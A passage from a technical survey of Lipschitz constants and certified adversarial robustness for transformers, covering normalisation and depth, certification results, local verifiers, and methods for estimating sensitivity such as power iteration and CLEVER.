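The bound of 17.5 can be lowered further. The query part of the Jacobian has norm at most 1, because the covariance matrix of points in a unit ball has norm at most 1. The largest column sum of $P$ is at most 7.2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the value and key parts each have norm at most $\sqrt{7.2}$. Adding the three bounds gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 6.4 over all these inputs. If the value matrix is the identity, the constant is also at least 1, since moving every token by the same small vector from $X=0$ moves every output by the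 same distance. The general bound of Castin and colleagues is therefore too large by a factor of between 8 and 54, and that of Hu and colleagues by a factor of at least two million.

The lower bound doesn't help in this example. At $R=1$ and $\gamma=1$, it matches the upper bound only up to 8 tokens, and at 197 tokens it is 0.51, which is weaker than the obvious lower bound of 1.

An input-dependent bound can be looser than a worst-case one. In one example, 197 tokens lie on a line, two at $+10$ and 195 at $-10$, and $A$ and $W_V$ are the identity. The tokens give $\|X\|^2=19{,}700$, and each token at $+10$ splits its attention equally between the two there, so $\|S_i\|=1/2$. The bound of Yudin and colleagues is then about 19,701, roughly four times the worst-case bound of 4,865, while the true pointwise constant is almost exactly 1. Shifting weight between identical tokens doesn't change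 the output, but the bound doesn't account for this because it takes the norms of the softmax Jacobian and of the tokens separately.

In an appendix, Yudin and colleagues keep the tokens and the softmax Jacobian together for one more step and get the bound $\sqrt N\,(1+2R^2\|A\|)\|W_V\|$. It equals 42 in the first column and 2,821 in the second. This bound is always below the general bound of Castin and colleagues, but it no longer depends on the attention map. All of these are upper bounds at a given input, so one can take the smallest.

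On real images the input-dependent bound seems to be tighter than in the two-cluster example. Yudin and colleagues computed the exact constant of individual heads on 100 CIFAR-100 images and report that their bound was the closest of the three. The comparison somewhat favours their bound, since they had trained the model with a penalty that lowers its softmax term.

### A norm in which length disappears

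Emadi removes the factor $\sqrt N$ by measuring a perturbation by its largest change to any single token, $\max_i\|\varepsilon_i\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a token. A weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so averaging with fixed weights cannot increase this norm. For example, if all tokens attend only to token 1 and it changes, all $N$ outputs change, but none by more than the size of that change times the spectral norm of the value matrix.

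For a layer with several heads $h$ and an output matrix $W_O$, Emadi proves the bound

$$\|W_O\|\sum_h \|W_V^h\|\Big(1+\frac{2\,\theta_h B^2}{\sqrt{k}}\,\|W_Q^h\|\|W_K^h\|\Big).$$

$B$ is the length of the longest token, and $\theta_h$ is the largest value that the infinity-to-1 norm from the previous section takes in head $h$, so it is at most 1. In the 197-token example, again with $\|A\|=1$, the bound for a single head is $1+2\theta$, which is at most 3 at any sequence length.

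Emadi's bound and the bound of Yudin and colleagues both equal 3 for uniform attention, which is the worst case in Emadi's norm. When every row puts all its weight on one token, Emadi's bound drops to 1. The bound of Yudin and colleagues then ranges from 1, if every token attends to a different one, to 14, if they all attend to the same one.

The lower bound of Castin and colleagues shows that the $\sqrt N$ in earlier bounds is real when one measures changes in total Euclidean length. Emadi therefore goes too far in calling the factor spurious on the grounds that transformers handle sequences of varying length without becoming correspondingly less stable. Converting Emadi's bound to total Euclidean length multiplies it by up to $\sqrt{197}$, which turns 3 into 42, the result in Yudin and colleagues' appendix.

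Emadi's norm suits an attacker who can change every token by a fixed amount. A max-norm budget of $8/255$ lets an attacker move each patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels by a Euclidean length of 0.87 and the whole image by 12, which is $\sqrt{196}$ times as far. If the classifier uses a single output token for its prediction, the largest change in any token is also a more natural measure than the sum of changes over all of them. The new norm has no such advantage for an attacker with a fixed total Euclidean budget, who could use all of it on one patch.

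### What normalisation does

All of these bounds except the one for very large tokens need a limit on token size, which normalisation layers provide. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. A small constant $\epsilon$, added to the variance before taking the square root, keeps $\sigma$ away from zero. With scale 1 and shift 0, every output token has length close to $\sqrt d$, which is 27.7 for BERT's 768 dimensions. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, doesn't subtract the mean or add a shift.

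Castin and colleagues point out that attention after RMSNorm is equivalent to attention on tokens of length 1 with rescaled weights. This doesn't make the bounds smaller, because the rescaling increases $\|A\|$. If $\|A\|$ is 1 for tokens of length 27.7, the equivalent $\|A\|$ for tokens of length 1 is 768. The first column of the table therefore describes a much less sensitive layer than one would expect in a trained model.

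Emadi shows that the norm of LayerNorm's derivative is at most the largest learned scale divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the token's entries. When the entries are nearly equal, $\sigma$ is tiny, so dividing by it magnifies small differences between them and the derivative can be very large. For example, a token with entries 1.01, 0.99, 1.01 and 0.99 has a standard deviation of 0.01. Raising the first entry by 0.001 and lowering the third by 0.001 changes the normalised token by about 100 times as much as the original, ignoring $\epsilon$.

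Over all inputs, only $\epsilon$ keeps LayerNorm's derivative finite. The worst-case constant is the largest scale divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$, which is 316 for a scale of 1 and the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. The derivative gets this large near tokens with equal entries, and RMSNorm has the same problem near the zero vector. Typical tokens are far from both cases. With a scale of 1, LayerNorm's derivative at a token with $\sigma=10$ is at most 0.1. A worst-case bound for the network still has to use 316 unless one can prove that no perturbation within the budget makes $\sigma$ small.

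### Heads, residual connections and depth

The usual bound for multi-head attention adds up the Lipschitz constants of the heads. This assumes that the same perturbation is the worst for every head and that all the resulting changes point in the same direction. Yudin and colleagues show that if the layer first concatenates the head outputs, the square root of the sum of the squared constants is a valid bound. For 12 heads with equal constants, this replaces a factor of 12 with about 3.5, which must still be multiplied by the norm of the output matrix.

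A residual connection adds the output of each attention or feed-forward sublayer $\phi$ to its input $x$, so the Lipschitz constant of the sum $x+\phi(x)$ is at most 1 plus the constant of $\phi$. Luo and colleagues review this rule and the composition rule, which says that the constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. A feed-forward sublayer's constant is at most the product of its two weight norms, times about 1.13 if it uses GELU.

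A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual sublayers. If every $\phi$, including its normalisation, has constant 1, the product is $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million. Suppose that the $\phi$ in sublayer $k$ copies coordinate $k$ of its input and outputs zero everywhere else. Each $\phi$ then has constant 1, and adding its output to the input doubles coordinate $k$. After all 24 sublayers, 24 coordinates have each doubled once, so the true constant is 2. The product is more than eight million times too large, even though the constant of each sublayer is exact, because no perturbation points in the worst direction of more than one sublayer.

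Cancellation widens the gap. If $\phi(x)=-0.9x$, the rule gives a bound of 1.9 for $x+\phi(x)$, whose true constant is 0.1. In attention, the worst inputs can differ between layers, as can the worst directions. For example, a layer may be extremely sensitive at a token with a zero query, but the layers below may never produce such a token.

Emadi applies these rules to complete blocks. In the now usual design, pre-norm, the normalisation comes before each sublayer, and the block's constant is at most

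$$\big(1+\ell\,L_{\text{att}}\big)\big(1+\ell\,L_{\text{ff}}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the constant of LayerNorm and the two $L$ are those of attention and the feed-forward sublayer. In the older post-norm design, where normalisation follows the residual sum, the bound is $\ell^2(1+L_{\text{att}})(1+L_{\text{ff}})$. Neither depends on the sequence length or on the position of the block in the network. But the network's bound is still the product over all blocks. With both $L$ at 1 and $\ell$ at its worst-case value of 316, twelve pre-norm blocks give $317^{24}$, about $10^{60}$.

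Emadi also tracked a rough indicator of attention sensitivity in the 774-million-parameter models, the product of $\theta$, the squared token size and the norms of the four attention matrices. At the end of training, its median over the 36 layers was about 94,000 in the pre-norm model and 2,700 in the post-norm model, even though the pre-norm model trained more smoothly. The pre-norm value is high partly because the indicator uses token sizes before normalisation, which grow with depth in a pre-norm model, while the attention bound needs the sizes after normalisation.

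To keep the product from exploding, each sublayer has to contribute less as the network gets deeper. If each of 24 sublayers has a constant of $1/24$, the product is only $(25/24)^{24}\approx2.7$. The part of Emadi's attention bound that contains $\theta$ includes a product of four weight norms, so scaling each norm by $D^{-1/4}$ in a network of $D$ layers makes that part shrink as $1/D$. Emadi uses this to derive the exponent already used in DeepNorm, a method for training transformers with over 1,000 layers.

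However, the derivation leaves out the value part, which contains only two of the four matrices and so shrinks only as $1/\sqrt D$. For 1,000 layers with all other factors equal to 1, the value parts alone make the product about $3\times10^{13}$.

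## What can be certified for a transformer

A certified radius is the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying worst-case bounds over twelve transformer blocks gave a constant of about $10^{60}$, which makes the radius too small to be useful. Researchers have therefore either built transformers whose layers have small constants or bounded an ordinary transformer's response only near one input.

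### Replacing the dot product

The L2 attention of Kim and colleagues scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, divided by $\sqrt k$. A token whose key is far from the query gets an exponentially small weight, so it adds almost nothing to the variance that makes the derivative of dot-product attention unbounded. For the three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, where dot-product attention had a derivative of 67, L2 attention with all projection weights set to 1 has a derivative of about 1. This derivative never exceeds 1.65, however far apart the outer tokens are.

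The proof requires the query and key matrices to be equal and each head to include an extra matrix. The Euclidean bound still grows slightly faster than $\sqrt N$ with the number of tokens $N$. For 197 tokens, one 64-dimensional head and weight norms of 1, the bound is about 24 regardless of input magnitude, partly because the extra matrix shrinks the output by a factor of at least eight.

Accuracy fell only slightly, if at all. Kim and colleagues trained character-level language models on newspaper text with a fixed learning rate. The best test loss was 1.017 with dot-product attention, 1.008 with L2 attention, and 1.029 when they also divided each L2 attention layer by its bound to make its Lipschitz constant at most 1. That last model needed 16 layers to reach its best loss, while the dot-product model needed 8. With two layers, its loss was clearly higher than the dot-product model's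 (1.246 against 1.061).

LipsFormer, an image transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes more of the network. Brau and colleagues describe it as computing attention scores with a scaled cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, and weighting its residual connections to limit each sublayer's contribution. Its normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries but does not divide by their standard deviation, which removes the factor that made LayerNorm's worst-case constant 316. Menon, Franco and Günnemann point out in *LipShiFT* (2025) that the LipsFormer paper reports ImageNet accuracy but no Lipschitz constant for the model and no robust accuracy.

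A newer design gets a constant of exactly 1, though only in a restricted sense. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output from the token instead of adding it:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x-\eta\sum_j p_j(x)\,Ay_j ,$$

where the $y_j$ are the context tokens and the weights $p_j$ are a softmax over the scores $x\cdot Ay_j$. The value matrix has to equal $A$. The sum is then the gradient of $\log\sum_j e^{x\cdot Ay_j}$, a convex function, and the layer takes one step of gradient descent on it. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention row. The eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and the largest $\|Ay_j\|^2$, so any step size $\eta$ up to 2 divided by that maximum keeps the norm of the derivative at or below 1. With a plus sign, the same covariance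 would stretch the perturbation.

This bound holds when $x$ moves and the context stays fixed. An attacker who perturbs an image moves every token at once, including those in the context. Furuya and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant with respect to the context is finite, but it depends on the input domain and the depth, so the certificate formula can't use a constant of 1.

### Language models with an enforced bound

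Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested most directly how much performance a language model loses when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. They removed all normalisation layers and divided attention scores by $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$, which gives attention a constant of 1 if queries, keys and values have root-mean-square size at most 1. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, $\frac{D-1}{D}x+\frac1D\phi(x)$ in a network of $D$ layers, whose constant is at most 1 if that of $\phi$ is at most 1. After every training step, they capped the norm of each weight matrix, either by rescaling the whole matrix or by shrinking only its largest singular values.

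The bound on the whole network comes from bounding how large the tokens can get at each layer, using those sizes to bound each sublayer, and then combining the sublayer bounds. The size of a change here means its root-mean-square size in the token that changes most. The table gives the results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
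|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight norms up to 8, hard cap | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Weight norms up to 8, rescaling | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matched the ordinary transformer also used four times as much training text. A margin of 10 and a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ give a certified radius of $10^{-263}$, far below the rounding error of any number format in use.

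The bound becomes very large because the weighted average keeps it small only when $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant near 1. Two feed-forward matrices of norm 16 can have a product of norm 256, and averaging that into each of 24 layers gives a factor of about 11.6 per layer, or $4\times10^{25}$ in total. Attention makes the bound even larger, since its Lipschitz constant grows with the square of the token size and the bound on token size grows from layer to layer.

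Accurate language models may not need enormous constants. In the model with the bound of $10^{264}$, the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. On the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a larger standard baseline, though they warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They tested adversarial robustness only on small image networks without attention.

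### Certified accuracy on images

For image models, the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius no smaller than a chosen target. A common target is a Euclidean radius of 36/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, that allows a shift of 36 brightness steps in one value or about 0.65 of a step in every value. A perturbation that changes every value by the full max-norm limit of 8/255 is about twelve times as long.

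*CertViT* (2023) starts from a pretrained vision transformer and alternates between a step that lowers the Lipschitz bound and a step that restores accuracy. Menon and colleagues report that, with L2 attention, the model classifies 75.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 33.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it classifies 36.3% correctly and certifies 2.3%.

Menon and colleagues' LipShiFT does much better by removing attention. It keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but mixes information by shifting some of each patch's features to a neighbouring patch. A shift only moves numbers around, so it cannot enlarge a perturbation. LipShiFT's certified accuracy is 63.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on Tiny ImageNet, with clean accuracies of 71.8% and 36.2%. Its Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 is 192, so a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of at least 27. Adding generated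 training images raised the constant to 427, but certified accuracy still rose to 65.2% because the margins grew by a larger factor.

These certificates are open to doubt because Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant at inference by one minus the dropout rate, to compensate for the random deletion of features during training. They used PyTorch, where dropout does nothing at inference, so the factor may make the constant too small. In their comparison, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to the scaling.

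Other certifiers have had similar problems. Brau and colleagues note that power iteration, the standard way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. They also describe a formal check of a widely used certifier. The check led to a model with certificates for 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed within the certified radius.

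The strongest Lipschitz-based results also come from networks that use shifts. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their network alternates shifts with orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. With two billion parameters, it reaches 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separately trained model reaches 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

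### Bounds around one input

An ordinary transformer may still have a provable radius at a particular input. In 2020, *Robustness Verification for Transformers* introduced the first algorithm for certifying such a radius. The paper identifies two difficulties that earlier verifiers did not face: attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and each position's output depends on every other position.

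The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 and each attention weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights add up to one, so the output is exactly 10, but interval arithmetic ignores that constraint and gives a range of 8 to 12. Linear bound propagation keeps more of the dependence between numbers by bounding each one above and below with linear functions of the perturbation $\delta$.

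1. Queries, keys and values are linear in the tokens, so the bounds pass through the weight matrices without any new error.
2. A score is a sum of products $qk$. If $q$ lies in $[l_q,u_q]$ and $k$ in $[l_k,u_k]$, then $qk\le u_kq+l_qk-l_qu_k$ and $qk\ge l_kq+l_qk-l_ql_k$. Each plane is off by at most the product of the two ranges' widths.
3. The exponential is convex, so a tangent line bounds it from below and the chord between the ends of its range bounds it from above.
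4. The softmax denominator is a sum of exponentials. Its reciprocal is also convex and gets the same treatment.
5. Multiplying each exponential by the reciprocal gives a weight, and multiplying the weights by the values gives the output. Both steps use the planes from step 2.

After the last layer, each logit difference has a lower bound $b+a\cdot\delta$. The minimum of this bound over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is $b-\epsilon\|a\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm from the first-order rule. If this minimum is positive for every rival class, no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. Repeating the calculation with larger and smaller $\epsilon$ finds the largest radius the method can certify.

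The errors are tiny when a perturbation changes the scores only slightly. At the midpoint, the chord overestimates the exponential by about 2% if a score lies between 0.8 and 1.2, but is nearly four times too high if the score lies between −1 and 3. A score of 100 can move by 2 when one token changes by 2%, so even small changes to the input can make the bounds loose in a network with large scores. Each layer also starts from ranges that the previous layer has already widened.

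DeepT, a verifier from 2021, represents each number as a linear function of shared noise variables, so it can track how quantities with a common cause depend on each other. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) considers language models that read from left to right, where each state depends on all the earlier ones. It rewrites a one-layer model as a two-layer recurrent network so that the verifier can process the text step by step. The verifier covers text edits that a user specifies as a program, which are closer to a real attack on text than perturbations within a ball around a word vector.

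The layer bounds from the previous section offer an alternative that takes less computation. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues derive local bounds for unmodified attention and obtain non-trivial certificates for vision transformers. Each layer's bound must hold for every perturbation that can reach that layer, not just at the original input. If the first layer can double a perturbation, the second layer's bound must hold on a ball twice as large, and so on. Certifying a larger radius therefore raises the Lipschitz constants as well as the size of the perturbation they multiply.

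Randomised smoothing avoids the analysis of attention, but it certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Brau and colleagues show that the method also rests on a Lipschitz argument. After a fixed transformation, the vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for any model, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma=0.5$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.64. The guarantee is probabilistic because the vote shares can only be estimated by sampling, and each prediction needs many runs of the model.

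Noise added inside the network must be scaled to the sensitivity of the layers before it, so the problem of attention returns when those layers include attention. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that noise works as the theory predicts when added after the linear patch embedding, the first layer. When added after an attention block, it left accuracy unchanged at every noise level and provided no certification.

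### Between the certificate and the attack

A small certified radius can mean that an adversarial example is close or that the bound is loose. The network of 24 sublayers in the previous section had a true constant of 2 and a product bound of $2^{24}$. If these are constants for a logit difference with margin 2, the product bound gives a certified radius of about $10^{-7}$, although no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the prediction. CertViT's certificates leave 42% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified but uncertified, and an attack might succeed on anywhere from none to all of them.

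Running an attack narrows this down, because true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy, if the certificates are sound, and the accuracy under attack. Menon and colleagues give both figures for LipShiFT and for three convolutional networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255:

| Model | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipShiFT | 71.8% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
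| SLL | 73.3% | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| CPL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 71.3% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 87.0% | 78.1% | 82.3% |

For LipShiFT, only 1.8% of the images remain undecided, provided the dropout factor hasn't inflated the certificates. On Tiny ImageNet, 4.0% remain undecided. SLL has higher certified accuracy than CPL but lower accuracy under attack, so their ranking depends on the measure. The ranges between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack overlap for the two models, so we can't tell from these figures which is more robust. CHORD LiResNet is more robust than the other three models, since its certified accuracy exceeds their accuracy under attack.

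### The price of the constraint

The main objection to Lipschitz constraints is that they reduce accuracy. The language model with a bound of 10 predicts about half as many tokens correctly as the ordinary one, and 57% accuracy on ImageNet is far below that of unconstrained models. Another objection is that a good classifier must change its answer sharply somewhere, which a small Lipschitz constant seems to prevent.

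But a classifier with a small Lipschitz constant can have any decision boundary, since scaling down the logits shrinks the constant without changing any prediction. For two classes, the signed distance to the boundary has constant 1 and certifies each input at a radius exactly equal to its distance from the boundary. So if images of different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier with constant 1 can classify every image correctly and certify it at radius $\epsilon$.

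Approximation theorems address whether actual architectures can represent such functions. Brau and colleagues review proofs that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any scalar function with constant 1 on a bounded domain. The question is still open for vector outputs. Furuya and colleagues extend the scalar result to their transformer, which can approximate any function that has constant 1 in the query token and a fixed constant in the context, regardless of the number of tokens. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that the network is of practical size.

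The Lipschitz constraint prevents training from enlarging the margins just by scaling up the logits, so larger margins require moving the decision boundary away from the data. Brau and colleagues describe losses that require a margin of $\sqrt2L\epsilon$, and they note that settings which favour large radii reduce clean accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's comparison on CIFAR-10 shows this trade-off. Their 256-million-parameter model has 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, whereas an older network, AOL, has 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at the same radius.

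Part of the accuracy gap comes from model size. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson made their network four times wider, its clean accuracy on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. The smaller network was therefore well below any accuracy limit the constraint imposes.

Certification is harder for language because texts with different correct continuations can be very close together. Newhouse and colleagues cap the root-mean-square size of each word vector at 1, so replacing one word moves the input by at most 2 in their norm. If the replacement changes the correct next word, an accurate model has to change its prediction within that distance. A certificate that covered the replacement would guarantee the same prediction for both texts, so the model would be wrong on at least one of them.

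## Measuring sensitivity in trained models

A robustness certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but most measurements on trained models give lower bounds, which make a model look safer than it is. The four common methods estimate different quantities.

| Method | What it returns | Compared with the local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | The pointwise constant | Never higher |
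| Random noise | The average gain over all directions | Never higher |
| Gradient ascent | The largest ratio of output change to input change it finds in a ball | Never higher |
| CLEVER | An estimate of the largest gradient norm in a ball | Higher or lower |

### Power iteration

The Jacobian $J$ of a single attention layer is usually too large to store. For 100 tokens of 768 dimensions, it has 76,800 rows and 76,800 columns, or about 5.9 billion entries. Power iteration finds its spectral norm without storing the matrix, because automatic differentiation can multiply $J$ or $J^\top$ by a vector.

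1. Draw a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $u=Jv$, the first-order change in the output when the input moves along $v$.
3. Compute $J^\top u$ and rescale it to length 1. This is the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the length of $u$ stops changing. That length is the estimate.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so $v$ soon points mostly along the most sensitive direction. Suppose one singular value is 2 and the other 76,799 are 1. A random start typically has 1/277 of its length along the most sensitive direction, so the first estimate is about 1.00. After six rounds, the estimate is within 0.2% of 2. Luo and colleagues note that the error shrinks geometrically, at a rate set by the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest.

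The result applies only to one input and does not show whether the function is steeper nearby, although Castin et al. and Yudin et al. both call it the local Lipschitz constant.

### How much random noise misses

It is simpler to add random noise to the input and divide the length of the output change by the length of the noise. For a scalar output with gradient $g$, noise $\delta$ of length $r$ changes the output by about $g\cdot\delta$. If the direction of $\delta$ is uniformly random, its component along $g$ has mean square $r^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The typical ratio is therefore

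$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb E\,(g\cdot\delta)^2}}{r}=\frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

An attacker who moves along the gradient $g$ changes the output at the full rate $\|g\|$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so random noise underestimates this rate by a factor of about 55, and at 224 by 224 pixels the factor is 388. For the smaller image, the largest estimate from 1,000 random directions is still about 16 times too small, and the chance that a single random direction reaches even half of $\|g\|$ is below $10^{-190}$.

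For a vector output, the root-mean-square ratio measured with noise is $\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values. This ratio equals the spectral norm if all $d$ singular values are equal, and is too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$ if only one is nonzero. A classifier with ten logits has at most ten nonzero singular values, so on a 32 by 32 colour image, where $d = 3072$, the ratio understates the spectral norm by a factor of at least $\sqrt{3072/10}$, or about 17.5.

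The size of this error differs between models, so estimates from random noise can also rank models wrongly. For example, two models might each have 100 inputs and 100 outputs. If every singular value of the first is 1, random noise gives a sensitivity estimate of 1. If the second has one singular value of 5 and the rest are 0.1, the estimate is 0.51. The second model seems about half as sensitive, but it amplifies a perturbation in its worst direction five times as much as the first does. Estimates for differential attention, which subtracts a scaled second attention map from a first, can have this error when they rely on random noise.

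The Frobenius norm is more useful without the division by $\sqrt d$, because it is never smaller than the spectral norm. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes how to estimate it from random projections without building the Jacobian. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is an upper bound on the pointwise constant. Some papers report a squared norm instead. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives $\|J\|_F^2/d$ as an average stretching factor, so a value of 4 there corresponds to a typical gain of 2.

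### Searching for the worst nearby input

Gradient ascent searches the ball for a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|/\|\delta\|$. Every ratio it finds is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. The procedure resembles PGD but needs no correct label, since it maximises the change in the output rather than the loss. A large change in the output does not necessarily bring the prediction closer to an error. The search has to start from a small random perturbation, because the squared output change has zero gradient at $\delta=0$.

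One can also run gradient ascent on the gradient norm. Luo and colleagues did this for common activation functions and confirmed their constants of $1/2$ for softmax and $1/4$ for the sigmoid. For attention layers, Castin and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for the inputs with the largest pointwise constant. It gave poor results, which they attribute to a highly non-convex landscape, so they had to construct sensitive inputs by hand.

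### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues tried to estimate the maximum gradient norm in a ball from a random sample of gradients. Their score is called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). It works as follows for one image and one rival class.

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5 around the image. Compute the gradient norm of the logit difference at each and keep the largest.
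2. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the logit difference at the image by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

This takes 512,000 gradients per target class for each image. Covering all 999 possible target classes for an ImageNet image would take over 500 million, so they scored only three per image.

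The method relies on the theorem that, as the number of independent samples grows, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maximum can approach only one of three families, if it converges at all. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because gradient norms in the ball have a finite maximum. Some bounded quantities lead to the Gumbel family instead, so they ran a goodness-of-fit test, which the reverse Weibull fit passed for nearly all images.

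The test can only check the sampled gradients. If a steep region is so small that no sample lands in it, it does not affect the 500 maxima. Dot-product attention can have such regions, because its derivative can be very large near a token whose query is zero. In a 64-dimensional query space, reducing a ball's radius to a tenth reduces its volume by a factor of $10^{64}$.

If the score were a true lower bound, no attack could succeed at a smaller distance. Weng and colleagues compared it with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the shortest successful perturbation. For random target classes on ImageNet, the average Euclidean score for ResNet-50 was 0.30, and the attack's average distance was 0.65. For Inception-v3, another convolutional network, the averages were 0.47 and 0.60. But the attack succeeded at a distance smaller than the score on 23% of the Inception-v3 images and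 2% of the ResNet-50 images, so the score was not a valid lower bound for those images.

Weng and colleagues describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small, but it was not small for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10. With the runner-up class as the target, that network's average score was 0.60 and its average attack distance was 0.26. The score also ranked networks unreliably. Of four networks for handwritten digits, the undefended convolutional one had the second-largest attack distance but the lowest score.

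### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A security guarantee needs a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and CLEVER's estimate may be above or below that distance.

His counterexample takes an undefended network $g$ and rounds every input value first, so that the new model is $f(x)=g(h(x))$ with

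$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, the rounding leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged, so adversarial examples stored as such images still work. But $h$ is a step function, so the gradient of $f$ is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and gives the model the highest possible score, as it would a constant model.

CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function is not Lipschitz because it has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz, and pointed out that samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. In his illustration, the ramps take up a fifth of each step. CLEVER would still detect ramps that wide on a 3,072-value image, because about 600 of the values would be on a ramp in every sample. For all 512,000 samples to miss the ramps, the ramps would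 have to take up much less than one part in 1.6 billion of each step. The counterexample still holds, since a function with ramps that narrow exists.

The exact Lipschitz constant would also be misleading here, but in the opposite direction. With ramps that steep, it could be over a billion times that of $g$, so the certified radius would be almost zero even though the nearest adversarial example would be about as far away as before.

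Goodfellow also argues that CLEVER can fail because computers have finite precision. Every function computed with finite precision is either constant or has jumps, and very small gradients can round to zero. A CLEVER score does not show whether this has happened, so a good score could mean either that the model is robust or that the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for people who know how their network processes its input. Someone who knows that the network contains a rounding step can treat that step as the identity when computing gradients. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer convolutional network for ImageNet. For random targets, the average score was 0.36 without any input transformation, 0.26 when the network first reduced each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so masking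 the gradients no longer raised the score. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated final softmax can't flatten its gradients.

This substitution deals with the staircase, but Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows about the masking may be able to remove it. His objection about silent failures still applies when the masking comes from inside the network or when nobody has noticed it, so Weng and colleagues claim too much when they say they remedied his concerns. Their substitution also doesn't explain the Inception-v3 images, where the score was too high without any deliberate masking.

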